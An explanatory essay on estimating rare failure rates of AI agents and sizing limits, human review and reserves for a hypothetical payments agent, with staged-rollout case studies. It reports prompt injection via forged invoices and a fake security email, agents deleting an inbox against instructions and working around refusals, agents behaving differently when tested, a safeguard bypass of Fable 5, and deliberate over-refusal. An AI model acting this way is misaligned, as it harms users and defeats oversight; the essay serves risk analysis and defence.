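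Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of failure on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An error of up to a factor of ten is large for an insurer, but a conventional test of the same queries might have recorded no failures. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source.

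A later test was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real users' prompts that were labeled toxic in a public dataset. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

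They divide the error into parts. Random noise in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that forecasts tended to be overestimates. The true scores may also curve away from the straight line in either direction. The worst error occurs when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test missed by chance, because the forecast is then too low and the test scores don't reveal the problem. If one invoice in 5,000 contains a hidden command, about 40 will reach the payments agent in a year, but a random test of 3,000 invoices has a 55% chance of including none.

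Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of about three. The payments company rents its model, so it probably couldn't do this, but the provider could. As Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge, training against a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer, so someone has to check the result with measurements not used in training.

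Ten thousand tries per question takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to get by with fewer. They altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration afterwards. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording might not hold for another.

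The correction works only if the altered model fails in all the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how estimates become erratic or collapse when the altered model fails often, but seldom in one of the ways that matter for the original. A reader made a related objection to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post about a similar shortcut. An altered model might learn to call people "numbskull" but never "buffoon", and the estimated rate of insults would then leave out those that use "buffoon". Similarly, testing an agent altered to fall for fake changes of bank details would reveal little about how often the original makes duplicate payments.

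Anyone comparing these methods needs a way to score estimates of very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers one that still works when a method returns exactly zero and lets the user penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The payments company would probably want to penalise underestimates more, because an overestimate leads to some idle reserves or unnecessary checks, while an underestimate could leave it unable to pay its suppliers.

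### Combining expert judgements

For attacks that have never happened, experts may be the only source of estimates. Asking them for a single overall probability tends to produce numbers that are hard to check. Murray and colleagues instead break a risk into quantities that an expert can reason about. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. In a procedure known as a Delphi study, experts give each quantity a most likely value and a range, see one another's reasoning, discuss it, and revise their answers.

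The separate estimates can be combined in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. For example, if a new AI model does better on a hacking test, the chance that an attack succeeds and the expected damage both change. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total each time, which gives a distribution of outcomes instead of one figure.

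*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect on one of them, and language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine risk models, the estimated harm was higher when attackers used the AI systems of the time than when they used no AI. It was much higher still for AI that could complete every task in two hacking benchmarks.

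The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. The language models gave probabilities close to the humans', but many of their quantity estimates were lower and their ranges narrower, and there is no reason to think the models had better information. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

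Their models concern criminals who use AI, but the payments company could estimate forged invoices the same way. Suppose its experts expect 20 serious attempts a year, with a 90% range from 5 to 80, and put the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying the central values gives 0.2 successful frauds a year, or one every five years. If the two uncertainties are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result runs from one fraud in about 70 years to nearly three a year.

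The average of that distribution is about 0.75 frauds a year, almost four times the central estimate, because the high values lie much further from the central estimate than the low ones do. An insurer who multiplied the experts' best guesses would therefore charge too little. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and that the limits of expert judgement for advanced AI have not been explored enough. More work would help most on the most uncertain input, which here is the chance of success. The company could narrow that range by paying a red team to send some forgeries.

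### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company made its 3,000 simulated payments from 300 invoice templates, each used ten times with different names and amounts. If the agent handles a given template either always correctly or always wrongly, the company has effectively run only 300 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%, or from 200 wrongful payments a year to 2,000. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, and the company can estimate it roughly by checking whether errors in other tests cluster by template.

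Test invoices may also differ from real ones. If 2% of live invoices are of kinds the test left out, such as handwritten bills or credit notes, the clean test result is no evidence about those 4,000 payments. An agent that got 5% of them wrong would make 200 wrongful payments a year from that source alone. It is also not enough for the two sets of invoices to look alike overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still, in a large enough deployment, have very different extremes.

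Attackers look for an invoice that works and then reuse it, so the invoices they send are not a random sample. Suppose a certain forgery fools the agent one time in 1,000. A criminal who can send it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. A failure rate per payment is therefore of little use. The company would do better to estimate how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices, and how much each success would pay.

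An agent might also recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would with real money. Simulated invoices often contain giveaways such as round amounts or suppliers with no history. Ziosi and colleagues warn that increasingly capable systems may make assessments less accurate, particularly when they act as agents. Running more trials doesn't help, because an agent that recognises the test could pass any number of them. Replaying last year's real invoices would make the test harder to recognise, and comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its live logs might reveal a difference.

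At about 550 payments a day, the agent would need 110 days to make 60,000 live payments. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the company will never reach that total on one version. After each update, the old version's record counts for less, and the company will need to review any limits it raised because of that record.

### Whether AI is failing less often

A single company's tests cannot show whether failures are becoming rarer in general. Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile, and found that incidents per unit of use fell 80% between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index, which grew by about 100% a year, averages reports from a public database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, such as banned accounts. Their usage index, which grew by about 350% a year, averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages,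 tokens, and business spending on AI models, with double weight on spending.

The ratio fell no matter which single series the researchers left out, and in 2025 it was between 11% and 31% of its starting value. When they left out every possible pair of series, the ratio rose in only one of the 36 combinations. That combination relied entirely on the companies' disclosures, which are incomplete for 2023.

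It is less clear what the ratio measures. It is based on three annual figures, and the incident index mixes real harm with near misses and misuse that a company blocked. The number of reports would rise with growing press attention and fall if interest in routine failures faded. Businesses also have good reason not to disclose their AI failures. The usage figures come mostly from consumers, and banned accounts have little to do with errors such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

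A comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about an eighth. OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, in which case the true violation rate fell further. An insurer might reasonably expect next year's agents to fail somewhat less often per task than last year's, but it has no grounds to cut an old failure rate by 80%. Trout and colleagues also point out that their ratio doesn't measure the absolute level of risk, so the insurer can't use it to set a starting rate for the payments agent either.

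## Setting limits, reviews and reserves for an agent

The 3,000 clean test payments are consistent with anywhere from a few to 200 wrongful payments a year, or more if the test invoices were unlike real ones. The company can launch the agent without narrowing that range. It can start with limits that work at any failure rate, then use the estimates to decide which payments a person should check and how much money to set aside.

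### Limits that work at any failure rate

Suppose the bank releases no more than $25,000 a day to new payees, and staff check the account often enough to notice a fraud within three days. A fraud then costs at most 3 × $25,000 = $75,000, instead of the $2 million in the account. This calculation doesn't require a failure rate, but it does depend on a realistic estimate of detection time. A forgery that arrives just before a holiday weekend might go unnoticed for five days and cost $125,000.

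In practice, the limit has to be high enough for ordinary business. If 5% of the $219,000 that the agent pays out each day, or about $11,000, goes to new payees, a $25,000 limit leaves room for a day with twice the usual amount. A known supplier whose bank details have changed must count as a new payee, because otherwise a forger could avoid the limit by posing as that supplier.

The bank or the payment software has to enforce the limit, since an agent may ignore an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a researcher whose agent deleted her inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". Agents can also work around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests and saw it continue by another method. A limit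 on the money leaving an account covers every method of payment from that account, including those that would remain open if only one tool were blocked.

Several other limits also work without an estimate:

- **Narrow permissions.** In Hurley's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks*, the security executive Diana Kelley argues that an agent gathering figures for a finance director should get read access to the systems it needs, and not the director's own access. The payments agent could likewise read supplier records without being able to edit them.
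- **Delays.** If the company holds each payment to a new payee for three days, staff who spot a fraud in that time can cancel it before any money leaves. New suppliers wait longer for their first payment.
- **A smaller balance.** Keeping three days of payments in the agent's account, about $660,000, cuts the largest sudden loss by two-thirds. Somebody has to top up the account more often, and the top-ups must not be automatic.
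- **Backups.** Like the databases that survived deletion, the supplier records need a copy that the agent can't delete.

### Which payments a person should review

Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrongful, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of a review. Letting the payment through costs *p* × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, and a perfect reviewer would prevent the loss. The company should therefore review a payment when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, which is the same as:

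*L > c ÷ p*

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that this kind of cut-off minimizes expected cost when the chance of error is known. If the estimate of that chance is too high or too low, costs rise with the distance between the estimate and the true value.

A clerk who handles 80 invoices a day and costs the company $320 a day spends about $4 of time on each one. With *c* = $4, the estimates from the test give very different thresholds:

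| Estimated failure rate | Wrongful payments per year | Review payments above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 200 | $4,000 |
| Average, uniform prior | 67 | $12,000 |
| Average, Jeffreys prior | 33 | $24,000 |
| Average, prior from clerks' record | 25 | $32,000 |

Reviewers miss some errors, so Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, subtracts the errors that remain after review. A review is then worthwhile only if *p* exceeds the remaining error rate plus *c* ÷ *L*. If reviewers catch 80% of wrongful payments, the cautious threshold rises from $4,000 to $5,000. If they catch 14%, it rises to about $29,000, because a review that catches few wrongful payments is hard to justify for a small payment.

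A single threshold also treats all payments as equally likely to be wrong. About 2,000 invoices a year give new bank details for a known supplier, which is the method forgers prefer. The experts' ranges for forged invoices averaged 0.75 successful frauds a year, which at $75,000 each would cost about $56,000. Reviewing all 2,000 costs $8,000, so the company should review them even though most are for small amounts.

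Errors that spread give a further reason to look at small payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that harm per action grows as people review less, because unreviewed mistakes feed later ones. If *a* is the share of actions without review and *h* the harm from one unreviewed action, the average cost per action is:

*c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)*

The number β measures how strongly errors spread. When β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review every action or none. When errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one of the paper's examples, an action's expected harm is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the best policy is for people to review about a fifth of actions.

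For the payments agent, the expected harm of an average payment at the upper bound is 0.1% of $400, or 40 cents, a tenth of the review cost. Reviewing a share of these payments would be worth its cost only if β were above 4.5, that is, if errors did more than 5.5 times as much harm when nobody was checking. A misread invoice format that affects a supplier's whole backlog could easily increase the harm that much. Checking 20 random payments a day costs about $29,000 a year and, if 5% of payments start being corrupted, has a 95% chance of catching a corrupted payment within three days.

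Agent platform companies are moving towards selective review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major platforms now let agents pause before consequential actions and wait for a recorded human decision, and Microsoft has argued for referring only the higher-impact or uncertain ones. In practice, supervision doesn't clearly follow that pattern. On Anthropic's public API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, and people tire of approving each one, though these tasks aren't always the ones with the most at stake.

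### Why the launch cap is stricter than the rule

At launch, the company might have a person approve every payment above $1,000, a quarter of the $4,000 threshold. The $4,000 figure already uses the cautious end of the estimate, but that 95% bound accounts only for chance in the 3,000 trials. The lower threshold adds a margin in case the tests misrepresent reality. It would be the right threshold if the agent got 0.4% of payments wrong, or 800 a year.

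Whether a factor of four is enough depends on what might be wrong with the test. In an earlier example, live invoices of kinds the test had left out added 200 wrongful payments a year, which would double the upper bound. The repeated templates could raise it tenfold. A factor of four covers the first problem but not the second. Cutting the cap to $400 would cover both, but writing more templates would probably cost less than reviewing all the payments above it.

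Engineers also choose safety factors by what they know and what extra strength costs. US rules require aircraft structures to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, while passenger lifts typically need ropes around ten times as strong as their load. Extra weight on an aircraft is expensive compared with a thicker lift rope, and manufacturers test whole wings and inspect them throughout their lives. Similarly, the company can accept a smaller factor where its tests closely resemble live work, and should want a larger one for payments it can't get back.

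**As low as reasonably practicable.** Under British safety law, an employer can leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. According to SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, the case usually cited is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the judge weighed the two against each other. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for gross disproportion, but its nuclear inspectors start from the rule that precautions for workers can cost up to three times their benefit, with a factor of two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. For novel situations, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* recommends building on existing good practice with more formal methods, including cost-benefit analysis.

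The company can work out the same ratio for its launch cap. Suppose 2,000 of its yearly payments are above $4,000, averaging $8,000, and another 14,000 are between $1,000 and $4,000, averaging $1,800. Lowering the threshold from $4,000 to $1,000 adds 14,000 reviews, which cost $56,000. At the upper-bound rate, they would prevent at most $25,200 in losses, so the cost is 2.2 times the benefit. At the uniform-prior average rate, the cost is 6.7 times the benefit. HSE's factors are for protecting people's lives, and the company has no obligation to spend $2.20 to save a dollar of its own money. But the ratio shows how cautious the cap is, and a finance director can challenge a number more easily than a description like "conservative".

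Some industries set explicit thresholds for acceptable risk in advance. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, where a certain level of performance triggers extra safeguards. These are easier to test than risk thresholds, but they don't measure how likely or how large a harm is, which makes it hard to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

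The payments company can do better because it can measure its losses in dollars. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard method that starts from how much an organisation can lose without endangering its stability. If the company could lose $100,000 before it had to delay wages, no single failure should be able to cost more than that. The $75,000 limit on new payees meets that test.

Another approach, used in European transport, requires a new system to be no riskier than the one it replaces. The clerks made about 40 wrongful payments a year. The agent would pass at the Jeffreys average of 33 but fail at the upper bound of 200, so the company would have to test or review more before claiming to meet this standard. It should also keep the clerks as the comparison when it updates the agent. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let total risk grow without anyone noticing.

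### When the analysis itself is wrong

These methods all assume that the company has done its sums correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this assumption can matter more than the sums. A calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so the full risk has two parts:

*risk = (risk if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)*

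Suppose the company calculates that a forger has a one in 100,000 chance each year of emptying the account, because the bank's limit would stop the transfers. There may be a 1% chance that somebody has made a mistake, for example by setting a limit that covers bank transfers but not card payments. If such a mistake would raise the chance of the account being emptied to one in 20 a year, the second part of the formula is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. The full risk is then about fifty times the calculated one, and the expected loss rises from $20 a year to about $1,000. An employee could remove much of that extra risk in an afternoon by trying to send more than the limit through each payment route.

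The 1% is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and another that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from two leading journals. A particle collider in New York ran for five years before two researchers found a gap in a key argument for its safety. In the robotaxi study described earlier, a term missing from a formula apparently made the forecasts several times too low.

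Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed analysis may overstate an ordinary risk as easily as understate it, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Their argument therefore matters little for everyday errors, where a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong hardly changes an estimate of 67 wrongful payments a year. It matters for the rare event that would empty the account. The argument's weakness is that the size of the risk if the analysis is flawed is usually a guess. No single analysis can fully allow for its own mistakes, but a second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the problem. This is why a limit that the bank enforces is so useful alongside an estimate of the agent's error rate.

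### Whether two safeguards multiply

Companies often multiply the miss rates of successive checks. Suppose an automated check misses one wrongful payment in 50 and a clerk misses one in five. If the two fail independently, both miss one in 250. But the payments that get past the automated check are probably more convincing. If the clerk misses four out of five of those, both checks miss about one in 62, which is four times as many and would use up a safety factor of four.

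To get the chance that two checks both miss a dangerous action, multiply the first check's miss rate by the second's miss rate *on the cases the first one missed*. Very few companies measure this, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives enough detail to work it out for coding agents. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%). An automated classifier, which checks each action and blocks risky ones, caught 937 (89%) and missed 116.

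If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught six. Adding a human check would have cut the missed commands to 110, a reduction of 5% instead of 14%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so some commands were probably hard for both to catch.

The company can make its checks less alike by giving them different information. A clerk who phones the supplier on the number already on file has evidence that the forger doesn't control. To measure the benefit, the company should test the clerk on forgeries that have already fooled the agent and the automated check, since success with easy forgeries is weak evidence of how well the three work together.

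### What too much margin costs

Reviewing all 200,000 payments would cost $800,000 a year, ten times the loss from wrongful payments at the upper-bound rate. Excess margin can also reduce output, which is less visible than the expense of review. Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who approve actions by hand, although the people who chose that mode may have been more productive anyway. Xu and colleagues suggest that organisations often keep human sign-off so that somebody is accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. Sign-off kept for that reason may not make mistakes any less likely.

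People who review an agent's actions may come to approve them by habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those actions are presumably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with planted commands gives better evidence, because all of those commands were dangerous. Testers caught about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than a company's staff would be. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual approval.

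Yan's experiment found better vigilance among people without software backgrounds, though it tested milder actions. In a simulated day, 113 participants supervised an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who were asked about every action approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose "ask me". They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Some participants may have approved the insurance because they wanted it. Still, the result suggests that showing people fewer prompts doesn't by itself make them more careful.

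Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. A greater number of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action than when the reviewer was sent about two-thirds of them. Because Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, the simulation shows only that the effect is possible, and the best share of actions to send to real reviewers could be quite different.

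Reviewer fatigue could undo the benefit of the launch cap. Reviewers check about 64 payments each working day under a $1,000 cap, but only eight under a $4,000 threshold. Suppose the agent is four times worse than the upper bound. If reviewers catch 80% of wrongful payments under either rule, the stricter cap costs $56,000 more but prevents about $81,000 more in losses. If the longer queue halves their catch rate to 40%, the stricter cap prevents only about $15,000 more in losses, which is less than its extra cost.

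**Moving to less protected tools.** People who find a safeguard tiresome can often avoid it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users escaped constant prompts, either by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is safe but takes work to maintain, or by switching the prompts off. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. An accounts clerk might respond to a slow approval queue by paying urgent bills from a personal banking login, where none of the agent's limits apply.

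Several changes could keep reviewers alert without lowering the margin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from an approval, and tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. The company could also add a few test forgeries to the queue each week and record how many the reviewers catch. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands, so people may think harder about one large decision than about many small ones. A reviewer might therefore do better with a daily summary for each new supplier than with a separate prompt for every invoice. The company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as proof that the agent is safe, because *Let the Agent Do It?* found that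 habit or fatigue could explain it equally well.

### Sizing the reserve

The reserve has to cover what gets past the limits and reviews. At the upper-bound rate, wrongful payments would cost $80,000 a year without review. Those above $1,000 account for $41,200 of that. Reviewers who catch 80% of these larger wrongful payments would save about $33,000, leaving $47,000. Adding one fraud at the $75,000 limit gives a reserve of about $122,000. Without the limit on new payees, the company would have to be ready to lose the whole $2 million account.

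The agent could still be four times worse than the bound. Ordinary errors would then cost about $188,000 a year after review, but they would happen about twice a day. The $47,000 would last three months, which should give staff time to notice the problem and tighten the limits, if someone is counting wrongful payments.

A large fraud gives no such warning. At 0.75 frauds a year, the chance of two or more in the same year, which would exhaust the reserve, is about 17%. If reviewers stop four in five of the forgeries that fool the agent, the chance falls to about 1%. If the same forgeries fool the reviewers too, the chance stays close to 17%, and the company should hold another $75,000 or insure that part of the risk.

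## Widening a deployment in stages

The $1,000 launch cap costs money while it stays in place, because clerks have to review thousands of payments that are almost certainly correct. The company can raise the cap once it knows more about the agent, and the most useful evidence will come from live payments. In a staged rollout, a company starts with a deployment small enough that it could withstand a bad outcome, then gives the agent more freedom only if the results are good. Keeping the cap at $1,000 instead of $4,000 for four weeks costs about $4,300 in extra reviews, and in that time the company gets evidence from about 15,000 live payments, five times as many as in the simulated test.

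### What to decide before a stage starts

| Choice | $1,000 stage | $5,000 stage |
|---|---|---|
| Whose invoices the agent may pay without review | Known suppliers | New suppliers too, after a three-day hold |
| Permissions | Send payments, read supplier records | The same |
| Largest payment without review | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Most that one fraud can take | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Length | 15,000 payments | 45,000 payments |
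| What staff count | Wrongful payments, near misses, attempted frauds | The same, with new suppliers listed separately |
| Who decides what happens next | Finance director | Finance director |
| When to go back | More failures than the cap allows | The same |
| When to stop | A successful fraud, or three wrongful payments in a day | The same |

The finance director decides because she answers for the losses. The manager who proposed the agent will find it harder to call a halt. The company should also write down the stopping conditions in advance, because after a failure people usually argue that it was a special case, as NASA's managers did with the eroded O-rings.

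The company can check a stopping condition against the failure rates it considers plausible. An agent as accurate as the clerks, with 40 wrongful payments a year, would make three in one day only about once in 13 years, so a false alarm is unlikely. An agent that made 800 a year would reach three in a day after about three days on average. The condition works only if staff find errors on the day they happen, so they have to check a sample of payments every day.

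### A rule for raising the cap

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* payments without a failure is 3/*n*. If *C* is the largest payment the agent may send without review, the upper-bound expected loss on a payment of that size is 3*C*/*n*. Suppose the company wants to keep this figure at or below $1. Then:

*3C ÷ n ≤ 1, so C ≤ n ÷ 3*

To keep the upper-bound loss per payment at or below $1, the cap in dollars can be at most a third of the number of clean payments. The launch cap is therefore $1,000, based on the 3,000 simulated payments. It can rise to $5,000 after 15,000 clean payments, or about four weeks of full use, and to $15,000 after 45,000. Using $4, the cost of one review, in the same formula would give the break-even threshold for reviews, so the company's choice of $1 keeps the safety factor of four.

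The company should start a new count at launch, because simulated invoices are weaker evidence than real ones. Payments that a clerk reviews can count too, if the company records what the agent originally proposed and treats every wrongful proposal as a failure.

One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74, and further failures raise it more:

| Failures in 15,000 payments | Cap | Total payments needed for a $5,000 cap, with no more failures |
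|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | $3,200 | 23,700 |
| 2 | $2,400 | 31,500 |
| 3 | $1,900 | 38,800 |

An agent as accurate as the clerks would make three wrongful payments in 15,000 on average, and would have only a 5% chance of making none. Its cap would move slowly towards $5,000, the amount at which a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 costs $1 per payment. After a year with 40 failures, the cap would still be about $3,800. Only an agent more accurate than the clerks can have a cap above $5,000 in the long run.

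Extending a stage after a failure gives a poor agent another chance to pass. Suppose the company accepts either 15,000 clean payments or 23,700 with one failure. An agent that fails 2 times in 10,000 then has nearly an 8% chance of reaching the $5,000 cap, instead of 5%. If the company allows many extensions, it should require a higher confidence level at each one.

After a model update, *n* strictly goes back to zero, because the new version has no record. Running the new version through the simulated payments would restore a cap of $1,000. If the provider keeps the old version available, a better method is to have the new one draft payments for the same invoices while the old one continues to send the money. After four weeks, the new version will have drafted 15,000 payments without putting any money at risk. If the provider replaces the model every three months and the company restarts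 the count each time, the cap can never exceed about $16,000.

Insurers usually widen cover in stages too, starting with low limits and raising them as loss data improve. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI agents because the data will lag behind the technology. The payments company has less of this problem because it needs only weeks to measure the version it is using.

The rule assumes that large payments fail as often as small ones. Of the first 15,000 payments, only about 1,050 would be between $1,000 and $4,000. If invoices of that size are harder, perhaps because they have more lines, only those 1,050 are good evidence. With no failures among them, the upper bound on their failure rate is about 0.3%, or $5 on an average payment of $1,800. The company could test more invoices of that size before it raises the cap.

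A clean stage is also very weak evidence about fraud. If forgers succeed 0.75 times a year, about 95% of four-week periods will pass without a successful fraud. The company should therefore keep the bank's $25,000 daily limit on new payees, however well the agent handles ordinary invoices.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic released an agent that works in the user's web browser in three stages. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the pilot, which began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. Anthropic blocked the agent from financial services and some other risky kinds of site, and by default the agent asked before it made a purchase, published anything or shared personal data. The main danger was prompt injection. In one test, an email made to look as if it came from a security team led the agent to delete the user's messages.

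| Stage | Who could use it | Test | Successful attacks with weaker defences | Successful attacks with new defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 users | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker with 100 tries per environment | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks by professional red teams | 3.8% | 0% |

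The November figures compare an older model, Sonnet 4, under the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 under improved ones. The 2026 figures are for Opus 5 without and with extra safeguards. In the same 2026 test, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against another model, Fable 5, with its safeguards on.

The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. The rate came from a mode in which the agent acted without asking, which Anthropic didn't recommend. A pilot that admits only 1,000 users, blocks bank websites and asks for confirmations limits the damage even at 11.2%. Anthropic said it had to get the rates "much closer to zero" before widening access, but it didn't name a figure. It opened the agent to all Max subscribers when the rate was 1.4%, and said even 1% was a meaningful risk.

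The percentages don't form a trend, because the attacks changed between stages. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the newest models had beaten every attack in the original test, so the company retired it. On the harder replacement, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, about twelve times its rate in the November test. The rate rose because the company had found better attackers, which a criminal might also have done, and not because the safeguards had weakened. A rollout that depends on passing a test should therefore include a new, harder test at each stage.

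At the general release, Anthropic also changed the default so that a classifier, instead of the user, approves each action. If losses rise, it will be hard to tell whether the wider access or the lighter supervision caused them. The payments company would learn more if it left a few weeks between raising the cap and admitting new suppliers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. The aim was for these partners to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Repairs were much slower. By late May, open-source projects had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws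 that Anthropic had reported to them, and some volunteers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. A small stage can reveal bottlenecks like this one, which lie outside the product and would not show up in any laboratory test of the model.

The limit on users failed almost immediately. A private online group got in through a contractor's access, according to Fortune (2026), and eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* relays a report that this happened on launch day. The group apparently didn't use the model for attacks, and Anthropic told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond its vendor's environment. But approving 50 partners means relying on the staff and contractors of 50 organisations, so a restricted stage limits losses only to the extent that its access controls work.

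On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such cyber capabilities generally. A week later the company released Fable 5 to the public with those capabilities blocked, and offered selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. An older model answered the blocked requests instead, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

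Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company's classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which meant refusing legitimate work more often.

The public release lasted three days. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases. The company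 then trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models.

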